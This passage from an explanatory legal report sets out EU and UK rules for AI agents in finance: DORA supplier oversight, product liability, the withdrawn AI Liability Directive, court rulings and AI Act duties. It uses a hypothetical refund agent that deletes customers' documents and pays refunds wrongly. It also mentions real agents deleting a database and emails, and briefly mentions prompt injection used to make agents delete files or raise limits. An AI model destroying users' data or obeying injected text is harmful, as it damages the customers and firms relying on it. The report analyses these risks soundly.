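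- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier.

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. They started from the registers that financial firms keep, assessed suppliers together with national supervisors, and let the suppliers respond before making final decisions, according to *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority.

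The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* sorted most of the 19 companies on the list by type of business, and the table uses similar groups.

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Consulting and systems integration | Accenture, Capgemini, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Software and IT services | FIS, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, SAP |
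| Data centres and telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion, Orange |
| Financial data | Bloomberg, LSEG |

### Whether model developers are on the list

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of providers designated for direct EU financial oversight. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also described the change as something that could happen eventually.

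A developer can apply for designation itself under Article 31, and the authorities must decide within six months. It might do so to reassure banks, although it would have to pay for its own oversight.

The list already covers some models through the companies that sell them. Google sells its Gemini models through Google Cloud, which is on the list. Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own models alongside those of other companies. Banks can rent Anthropic's Claude through Amazon or Google, and OpenAI's models through Microsoft. A bank that does so has a contract with a designated company, and the authorities can examine how that company runs the service.

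The authorities have weaker powers over a model's developer than over the cloud company that supplies the model. If the cloud company runs a copy of the model on its own computers, it may control when banks receive an update, and the authorities could ask how it tests new versions. But only the developer could explain why a new version decides claims differently. The authorities can require a designated cloud company to hand over information about its subcontractors, but a developer that only licenses a model may not count as a subcontractor.

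This also affects which companies are designated next. DORA counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a developer could qualify mainly through models that banks rent from cloud companies. But the ESAs start from the banks' registers. If those name only the cloud company, the developer will look less important than it is.

### What the overseer can do

Each designated provider has a lead overseer, the European authority responsible for the financial firms that hold the largest share of assets among the provider's users. The overseer works with a team that includes national supervisors to check whether the provider manages the risks it creates for those firms. They look at how the provider tests its systems and how promptly it reports incidents to the firms, among other things. The overseer can demand documents, question staff, enter business premises and seal records.

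Under Article 35, the overseer can then make recommendations, including on the roll-out of patches and updates. If the refund bank's developer were on the list, the overseer could recommend that it announce changes or release them to a few customers first. The overseer must issue recommendations within three months of finishing an inspection, and the provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. The banks might therefore wait about five months after an inspection to learn whether the developer would change its practice.

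DORA's daily penalties apply when a provider refuses to give information, allow an inspection or report on what it has done, but not when it rejects a recommendation. They can start only after at least 30 days. The maximum is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion a year would pay at most about €550,000 a day, or about €100 million over six months, which is half a percent of its yearly turnover.

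If a provider rejects a recommendation without a sufficient explanation, the overseer normally names the provider publicly. National supervisors must tell banks about the risk, and banks must take it into account. As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts. Such an order could cost a developer far more than the penalties, but it would also hurt every bank that relied on the model. Supervisors must weigh that disruption and give banks time to switch, so a developer with many dependent customers has less reason to fear an order.

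Oversight is also limited when a provider is based outside the EU. Banks may use a designated provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. To inspect premises abroad, the overseer needs the provider's consent and must notify the foreign authority, which can object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Their control over a developer that trains and updates its models in California would probably be limited too. If the overseer cannot inspect the premises, it must rely on the documents it has.

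### The UK regime for critical third parties

The UK has a similar regime, which grew out of the Bank of England's concern about cloud computing. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) traces it to 2021, when the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a small number of providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament created the powers in 2023. The Treasury chooses which companies the regime covers, usually on the regulators' recommendation.

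The Treasury's first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups, all of which are also on the EU's list. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate both AI and cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). The Treasury has so far chosen no specialist AI developer, though Lewis Silkin expects more designations as part of a rolling programme (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

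| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The ESAs | The Treasury |
| Designated so far | 19 companies | 4 companies |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
| Main instrument | Recommendations | Binding rules and directions |
| Sanctions | Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate, public naming, orders to banks to stop using a service | Public censure, restrictions on serving financial firms |

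UK regulators cannot fine a critical third party, but unlike the EU's overseers, they can order it to act. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, particularly during major incidents. The FCA also says that oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms and that designation is not authorisation. A UK regulator could probably use the regime to ask a designated cloud company how it controls model updates. It would have less reason to ask whether the model treats customers fairly, because that remains the bank's responsibility under the Consumer Duty.

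The EU and UK authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026. If one update broke agents at banks in London and Frankfurt, the agreement would at least give the authorities a basis for sharing what they learned from the cloud company.

### Bargaining with a large developer

Critics usually complain that supplier rules are written as if a bank can negotiate. A small bank that rents a model from one of the world's most valuable companies will probably be offered a standard contract that it must accept or go elsewhere. If it accepts, it would be responsible for terms it could not change.

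DORA partly addresses this by making the same demands of every bank. A developer that refuses to allow audits or help with incidents will struggle to sell services for critical functions to any bank in the EU, so it has a commercial reason to offer suitable terms to all of them. Goodwin says the unregulated technology companies it advises have faced such demands for several years, and it expects checks on developers to become as thorough as those on cloud companies. A small bank can also rent a model through a cloud company that already offers a contract written for DORA.

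But the answer covers only the terms on DORA's list. Goodwin advises suppliers to understand both what banks must demand and the limits of those demands. A small bank needs the most help getting notice of model updates, a right to keep an old version and adequate compensation, and DORA leaves it to negotiate these terms by itself. The Commission or another public authority could write standard clauses on these points, which Article 30 would oblige both sides to consider. The clauses would be voluntary, but if a developer refused them, a small bank could at least ask why.

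### Chains of agents and tools

Suppose a software company built the refund agent, ran it on a cloud company's computers and rented the model from a developer. The agent might also send documents to a translation service and use another company's agent to check for fraud. The bank would have a contract only with the software company and might never have heard of the others.

Under DORA, the contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions, and the bank must assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would prevent it or its supervisor from monitoring the work. Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/532 also requires contracts for critical functions to give the bank notice of material changes to subcontracting and time to object. If the software company replaced one developer's model with another's, it would probably have to warn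 the bank. If the same developer updated its model, the bank might never be warned, because the subcontractor would stay the same.

Some agents can find and connect to new tools while they work. If an agent sent customers' documents to a translation service it found this way, the firm would have a supplier that nobody had checked, with no contract or entry in the register. The practical solution is to limit the agent to a fixed list of approved tools, which DORA's access rules already support.

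The reply to the broader worry is that the bank remains responsible however long the chain of contractors is, so customers and supervisors do not have to trace it. That protects customers of a solvent bank but does less to prevent the next failure, because the company that made the mistake may be three contracts away from anyone with a duty to fix it.

### Many banks on the same model

Article 29 asks each bank to consider its own dependence on a supplier. If six banks each reasonably conclude that the same developer has the best model, together they create a risk that none of them took individually. The overseers are meant to look at the whole system, but their lists include no specialist developers, so they see this risk mainly through cloud companies.

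Model failures are also harder to spot than the cloud failures that prompted these regimes. When a model starts refusing valid claims, six banks might keep using it for a day or longer before anyone compares their results.

A bank can often change models more easily than it can move its data and software to another cloud, which could be an argument for the present rules. Switching is easier still if the bank has already tested a second model, although it would have to adjust the agent's instructions and repeat its tests. Easy switching shortens a failure once the bank has noticed it, but doesn't help before then. It could also count against designating a developer as critical under DORA, because difficulty of replacement is one of the criteria. The authorities could therefore leave a developer undesignated even though its next update made the same mistake at dozens of banks.

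### Companies outside finance

An online shop could use the same refund agent, on the same model, and suffer from the same update. No general EU rule would require the shop's contract to give it a broad right to inspect the developer or to guarantee help after such a failure. The shop would have no register to show a supervisor, and no overseer could question the developer on its behalf.

The shop would probably have a right to leave its supplier under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud and similar online services in every industry. After a notice period of at most two months, the supplier must normally complete the customer's move within 30 days and keep the service running meanwhile. This would help the shop change models, but not find out what had gone wrong.

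The closest equivalent to the bank's audit right is in data protection law. If the developer processes personal data for the shop, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires their contract to allow audits. These audits cover how the developer handles personal data, so they could help the shop find out what happened to a customer's documents, but probably not why the model refused a valid refund. The AI Act also requires model developers to give some information to companies that build on their models, as a later section explains.

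Other companies may also benefit from the banks' demands, because a developer that has written audit and incident terms for banks can offer them to everyone at little extra cost. Large customers might well get these terms by asking. A shop that signed up online with a credit card would have accepted the standard terms, and after the 02:00 update its only practical option might be to switch suppliers.

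## Compensation under product liability law

Supplier contracts decide which company bears a loss, but a customer who suffers one needs a separate claim. Product liability law provides a claim that does not depend on any contract. Someone whose kettle catches fire must prove that the kettle was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. This liability is strict, meaning that they do not have to prove the manufacturer was careless, so a manufacturer that tested every kettle may still have to pay.

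Strict liability is attractive when an agent fails because a customer could start to prove a defect by showing what the agent did to their documents. Proving that the refund bank was careless would require knowing how it tested updates and who was watching the agent.

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, is the new version and applies to products that companies place on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left out products launched on that day, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

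The start date matters for agents already in use. Suppose the bank launched its refund agent in October 2026 and the faulty update arrived on Monday 14 December. The 1985 rules would still govern the agent unless the update was a "substantial modification", which counts as launching a new product under the Directive. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. A bank that expected regular updates would argue that it had foreseen this one. If it won, its customers would have no product liability claim for their documents, because the 1985 rules do not cover lost data.

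### Software as a product and the bank as its manufacturer

The final text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) names software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, this applies whether the software sits on a customer's device or runs in the cloud. The recitals give AI systems as an example and treat any company that is a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so nobody can bring a product liability claim over the content of an e-book. Courts will eventually have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is information or faulty software, a question that is easier to settle when an agent deletes a file.

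The refund bank would probably count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use. It might object that it gave customers a banking service, and the Directive does not apply to services as such. But the agent is software, and the Directive protects any individual harmed by a defective product, including people who never bought it.

| Company | Position under the Directive |
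|---|---|
| Bank that builds its own agent | Manufacturer of the agent |
| Developer of the rented model | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective |
| Software company that sells the bank a finished agent | Manufacturer of the agent, together with the bank if the bank puts its own name on it |
| Importer or authorised representative of a developer outside the EU | Liable alongside the developer |
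| Volunteers who write free, open-source software | Not liable, but a company that builds their software into its product is |

Customers can claim the full amount from either the bank or the developer, who then divide the cost between themselves. Suing the bank would usually be simpler. Importers and authorised representatives are common in the trade in physical goods, but a Californian model that a European bank uses over the internet may have neither.

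Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's launch. The Directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. So the developer could not argue that the model worked perfectly when the bank first rented it. The bank did not write the update, but control also includes consenting to someone else's updates, which the bank did if it rented the model on terms that always supplied the latest version.

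The same approach applies to products that learn. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This could settle disputes over agents that find their own tools. If the refund agent sent documents to a translation service it had found on its own, and the service destroyed them, the bank might argue that it had never agreed to that service, since a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making the connection technically possible. But a customer could blame the agent itself, because the bank had built it to choose tools without supervision.

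### Proving a defect without understanding the model

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so it can perform badly without being defective. An agent that takes three weeks to answer a complaint is an example. An agent that destroys the customer's files is arguably defective, since the Directive now protects private data against destruction.

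A customer who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

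This right covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law. If a bank rents its model, a customer who sues only the bank can obtain the bank's logs, but may also have to sue the developer to see the record of what changed at 02:00, unless the bank received a copy under its contract.

Several presumptions reduce the need for such evidence. The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. An agent that deletes a customer's papers while deciding a refund is fairly similar, although the bank could reply that it had told the agent to clear out closed cases. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act may help a claimant. Once the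 defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

In technically complex cases, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The defendant can contest both the difficulty and the likelihood, and can try to rebut any presumption. The refund bank would have trouble rebutting a presumption about the lost documents, because 800 customers lost theirs within the same 30 hours.

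### Defences and time limits

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. It is not enough that the manufacturer itself was unaware of the defect. Developers of AI models will probably use this defence often, because even experts cannot predict everything a language model will do. The defence would not help much in the refund case, because running old claims through the agent would probably have revealed the change within an hour. The defect was therefore discoverable, even if nobody could have found its cause.

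The developer has a better defence in Article 11, which protects the maker of a component if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would argue that any language model makes occasional mistakes, and that the bank chose to let one delete documents permanently. The bank would answer that the agent had worked well until the developer changed the model. Customers would not have to wait for this dispute to be settled, because they could collect from the bank first.

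An attacker's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. If someone used prompt injection to make the agent delete files, customers could still claim full compensation, provided that the agent's vulnerability made it less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A customer's own negligence can reduce the claim. Neither a contract nor national law can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The usual clause restricting liability to a year's fees would therefore limit the bank's claims against the developer, but not those of the bank's customers.

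An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims expire ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. The ten years restart after a substantial modification but not after an ordinary update.

### The refund case, loss by loss

The Directive compensates individuals for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it excludes nearly all the money in the refund case.

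| Loss | Who bears it | Covered by the Directive? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.9 million in wrong payments | The bank | No | Recovery from customers, or a contract claim against the developer |
| €0.4 million in refused refunds | Customers | No | Payment law and the account contract |
| Private documents | Some of the 800 customers | Yes, if the loss costs them something | Contract and data protection law |
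| Documents that customers also use for work | The rest of the 800 | No | Contract and data protection law |

The bank cannot claim the €1.9 million because the Directive compensates only natural persons. It can ask customers to return the second refund under national rules on mistaken payments, although some of those rules protect people who spent the money in good faith. German law, for example, generally does not require repayment from recipients who no longer have the benefit of the money and did not know the payment was a mistake. The liability cap would limit the bank's contract claim against the developer.

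Customers whom the agent wrongly refused do not need product liability law, because the bank already owed them the money. EU payment law requires the bank to refund a payment that the customer never authorised by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The agent's mistaken rejection of a valid claim would be no defence. Other disputes, such as those over goods that never arrived, depend on the account contract and the card network's rules. In either case, the customer must realise that the refusal was wrong and challenge it.

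The documents are the only part of the case where the Directive adds much. A customer can recover the cost of restoring or replacing lost data, but has no material loss if they can download the file again for free or the bank restores it from a backup. If replacing a document cost €30, all 800 claims would total at most €24,000, about 1% of the €2.3 million that the agent wrongly paid or withheld. Such small claims are at least possible under the new Directive, which has no minimum, whereas the 1985 rules excluded the first €500 of property damage. Consumer organisations can also combine them in one action.

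The Directive excludes property only if people use it exclusively for professional purposes, but it excludes data that has any professional use. A laptop that a freelance translator uses for both work and family photographs is therefore covered, but a spreadsheet on it that combines household bills with client invoices is not. In the refund case, coverage of a customer's bank statements might depend on whether they also supported a tax return for a small business.

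Agents on personal devices fit the Directive better. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, describes an app that empties someone's photo library. Lost family photographs have no replacement cost, so their owner would mainly want compensation for distress, which the Directive allows only where national law does. The assistant that deleted more than 200 of its user's emails would raise similar questions, as well as the question of whether the user ever wrote emails for work.

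Data protection law may cover some of what the Directive leaves out. The General Data Protection Regulation treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The person must prove actual damage, but they can claim even if they used the document at work. Nannini and colleagues list both the Regulation and the Directive among the laws that agent providers must follow alongside the AI Act.

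### Which countries have passed the law

The Directive applies to companies only through national law, which each member state must adopt by 9 December 2026. Many will miss that deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, sorted the 27 countries by progress.

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
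| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. In February, its government introduced the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the first full reform of German product liability law since 1989. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new rules would apply from 9 December. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but still had no government bill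 in parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps its own law from 1987.

In a country that misses the deadline, customers generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and someone who loses money because of the delay may be able to sue the state. But a court can hardly read a right to compensation for deleted files into a 1980s statute about physical goods. If the refund bank had customers in Germany and Spain, the Germans could claim compensation for their documents from the first day, while the Spaniards might have to wait until their parliament passed a law implementing the Directive.

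The national laws will also differ. Covington (2025), a law firm's comparison updated in August 2026, found that nine countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, had chosen to keep the development risk defence, while Finland's draft left it out. A developer could therefore lose a case in Finland that it would win in Sweden. Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order defendants to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland's does not let courts enforce disclosure with fines. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden describe the difficulty a claimant must face in milder terms than the Directive does, which could make a presumption easier to obtain there. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether this milder wording is allowed.

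### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the first draft of the new Product Liability Directive. It covered fault-based claims, which national law governs and which can include financial loss and discrimination. It would not have made anyone strictly liable, but it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed a causal link between the two.

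The Commission listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in February 2025 and dropped it that year, saying it foresaw no agreement among the EU's lawmakers. It was trying to simplify EU law at the time. *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presenting the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27.

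Some opponents of the AI Liability Directive thought existing law was enough. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member of the European Parliament who had heard from many stakeholders that there was "no known case" outside the current legal regime. Others feared that the directive could harm innovation. Lagodinsky (2025) writes in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that supporters of the withdrawal, including Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, argued that more liability rules could discourage investment in Europe.

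Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, replied that the withdrawal would cause what the Commission wanted to avoid. Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP responsible for the proposal in Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the withdrawal left companies with 27 national liability systems and a "Wild West approach to AI liability". *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argued that the uncertainty would harm businesses as well as victims. Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, said in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that a law applying only after harm does not require any company to change how it designs its systems, although more companies would probably need insurance.

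The proposal was meant to make existing claims easier to prove, and the argument that no case fell outside existing law does not address this purpose. Someone with a valid claim may still lose because the company holds the evidence. The proposal would have made little difference in the refund case, because the bank owes customers their refunds whether or not it was careless. It would have mattered more to people who have no contract with the company that uses the agent, such as a job applicant whose application an agent wrongly discards. Such people usually have to prove fault, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover earnings the applicant lost by not getting the job.

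The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* summarises a September 2024 study in which Parliament's researchers suggested turning the proposal into a regulation on software liability in general. That would avoid the question of which programs count as AI, and a regulation would apply directly in every EU country. In October 2026 MEPs argued again about the proposal's withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and that one Green MEP wanted the law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, so it cannot replace a liability law.

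### How courts have classified automated systems

Courts have meanwhile dealt with automated systems under much older law. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal hearing the case took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

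On 14 February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which settles small disputes online, rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. This was negligent misrepresentation, a legal claim that doesn't depend on any rule about AI. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The same claim would fail under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which does not cover purely financial losses.

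Two weeks later, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result. The operator of a website with information about companies had used automated software to process official notices, and the software wrongly recorded that one company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the website's operator responsible because the operator had chosen to rely on software to publish the information.

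Both cases concerned the company that used the system, whereas *Mobley v. Workday*, in a US federal court in San Francisco, concerns a supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. In February 2023 he sued Workday, claiming that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. US employment law covers employers and their "agents", which in this older legal sense means people or companies that act on an employer's behalf. On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed it the traditional task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let Mobley proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling awarded any money or decided whether the software had discriminated.

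The reasoning in *Mobley* would apply more easily to a company that sold the bank a finished refund agent than to the developer of the underlying model, because the agent decides refunds for the bank while the developer rents out a general tool. If other courts adopt this reasoning, suppliers could face claims from people they have no contract with, for financial losses that product liability law does not cover. But Judge Lin was interpreting a discrimination statute, and no similar wording makes a bank's supplier liable for unpaid refunds.

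Software errors are harder to classify when the legal question is what someone knew or intended. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused customers' accounts to trade with a program belonging to another trader, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that B2C2 must have known that such prices were a mistake. In February 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known when writing the program and upheld B2C2's contract claim. That test works for a program that always follows the same rules, but no programmer decides in advance how a language model will handle each claim. A court would have to consider someone else's knowledge, perhaps that of the people who deployed the agent.

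Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and buy things for them. In March 2026 a US federal judge provisionally barred Comet from those accounts because, under computer misuse law written in the 1980s, a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month. The case was about whether Amazon could keep the agent out, so the ruling did not address who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

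US courts have also allowed product liability claims over AI. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of the app, rather than the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle without publishing the terms. The family could sue without waiting for a regulator, but because the case settled, no court decided whether the app was defective.

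### Speed, the cost of proof and business losses

People who prefer liability to regulation often argue that it is faster, because an injured person can sue without waiting for an authority to investigate. Moffatt had a decision 15 months after buying the ticket. Liability also reaches companies outside financial supervision, such as an online shop that uses the same refund agent. It can influence a company before anyone sues, since insurers may ask about backups and spending limits when deciding whether to cover an agent.

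How quickly a claimant is compensated depends on the size of the claim and how difficult it is to prove. Moffatt needed only a screenshot and the airline's policy. Mobley's case was still at a preliminary stage after 27 months, because he has to show a pattern in decisions he cannot see. A bank customer with a €100 loss will not spend €5,000 on an expert report. The Directive's presumptions should make some of those reports unnecessary, and a collective claim can spread the cost of the rest. But as Nicolas points out, only the first judgments will show which software faults justify compensation, and these are probably years away.

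Member states must publish final judgments by their appeal courts under the Directive, and the Commission must keep a public database of them. The database will eventually provide a public account of how particular products failed, which banking supervision does not. It will omit settlements and small cases that end in a lower court, which probably include most claims about deleted files.

The exclusion of business losses is a more lasting limit. Data loss was the most common harm in the recorded real-use incidents. The Directive now covers it, but not for professional data, and many of the best-known cases involve coding tools, which handle such data. A company whose agent deletes its customer database, as Replit's agent did to Lemkin's, can rely only on its contract with the supplier and ordinary negligence law. The Directive also does not cover companies harmed by someone else's agent,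 so Hugging Face's reported lawsuit against OpenAI will have to rest on other law.

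## The EU AI Act's rules for agents in high-risk uses

Unlike product liability law, the AI Act mainly requires companies to test, document and monitor certain AI systems before any harm occurs. Its strictest duties will not apply to agents in banking until December 2027, and even then they would probably not cover the refund agent.

### How an agent comes under the Act

The Act covers agents because they are AI systems. The definition in Article 3, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that reads a complaint and sends money fits this definition. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers left "agent" undefined on purpose, so that they would not have to rewrite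 the Act whenever the technology changed. The term "Agentic AI" entered the Act only in July 2026, in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, and no duty for agents depends on it.

A company's duties depend mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because the provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, essential services and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that uses the same model to write marketing emails is not.

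The refund agent probably falls outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. The nearest entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and the agent does neither when it decides whether a bank owes somebody a refund. If the agent also estimated how likely a claim was to be dishonest, the bank could rely on an exception for detecting financial fraud. For customer service agents like this one, the Act mostly requires transparency, according to Nannini and colleagues.

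The bank would still have to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and support its staff in learning about AI. Neither duty would have stopped the double payments or required a report about them. The Act's duties are lighter for an agent that can lose €1.9 million overnight than for a credit-scoring tool that only advises an employee, because lawmakers wrote the list of high-risk uses to protect people's rights and access to important services. The size of a bank's losses does not affect whether a use is on the list.

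### The refund agent with power over credit limits

Suppose the bank also lets the agent raise and lower customers' credit card limits. To set a limit, the agent has to judge how much the customer can repay. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines define an evaluation of creditworthiness as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. This definition closely matches the agent's new task.

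The Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in May. According to the law firm William Fry, a system that evaluates creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does. The bank's agent would therefore be subject to the high-risk duties even if it mostly handled refunds and credit limits were a small part of its work. The bank could keep refunds outside those duties by giving them to a separate agent, provided that agent did not also help to assess customers' credit.

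Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, for example those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their finances or behaviour. The agent would profile every customer, so the bank could not claim the exemption by having an employee approve each new limit.

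Since the bank built the agent for its own use, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a bank that bought a refund agent from a software company and then used it to set credit limits would also become the agent's provider. Two changes to that article in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) could help such a bank. The software company must now give the bank technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many suppliers will probably add such a statement to their terms.

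The other change will let authorities fine companies that supply a model for a high-risk system if they don't agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and help they will give. The Act already required this agreement. DORA puts no such duty on a developer that authorities have not designated as critical. But Article 25 does not expressly require notice of a model update, so the bank would still have to negotiate that.

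### What the bank would have to do

The main requirements for the agent itself are in Articles 9 to 15.

| Requirement | What the Act requires | For the credit-limit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and test against measures chosen beforehand | Set a maximum error rate and a maximum gap between groups of customers, and test both after every update |
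| Data | Check training and test data for errors, gaps and bias | Look for bias in the old credit decisions that the bank uses to adjust or test the agent |
| Logging | Record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and substantial modifications | Record each decision, the data consulted, the tools called and the model version |
| Human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it | Give someone on duty at night the means to suspend it |
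| Accuracy and security | Declare how accurate the system is, and make it resist errors and attacks | Prevent text hidden in an uploaded document from raising a limit |

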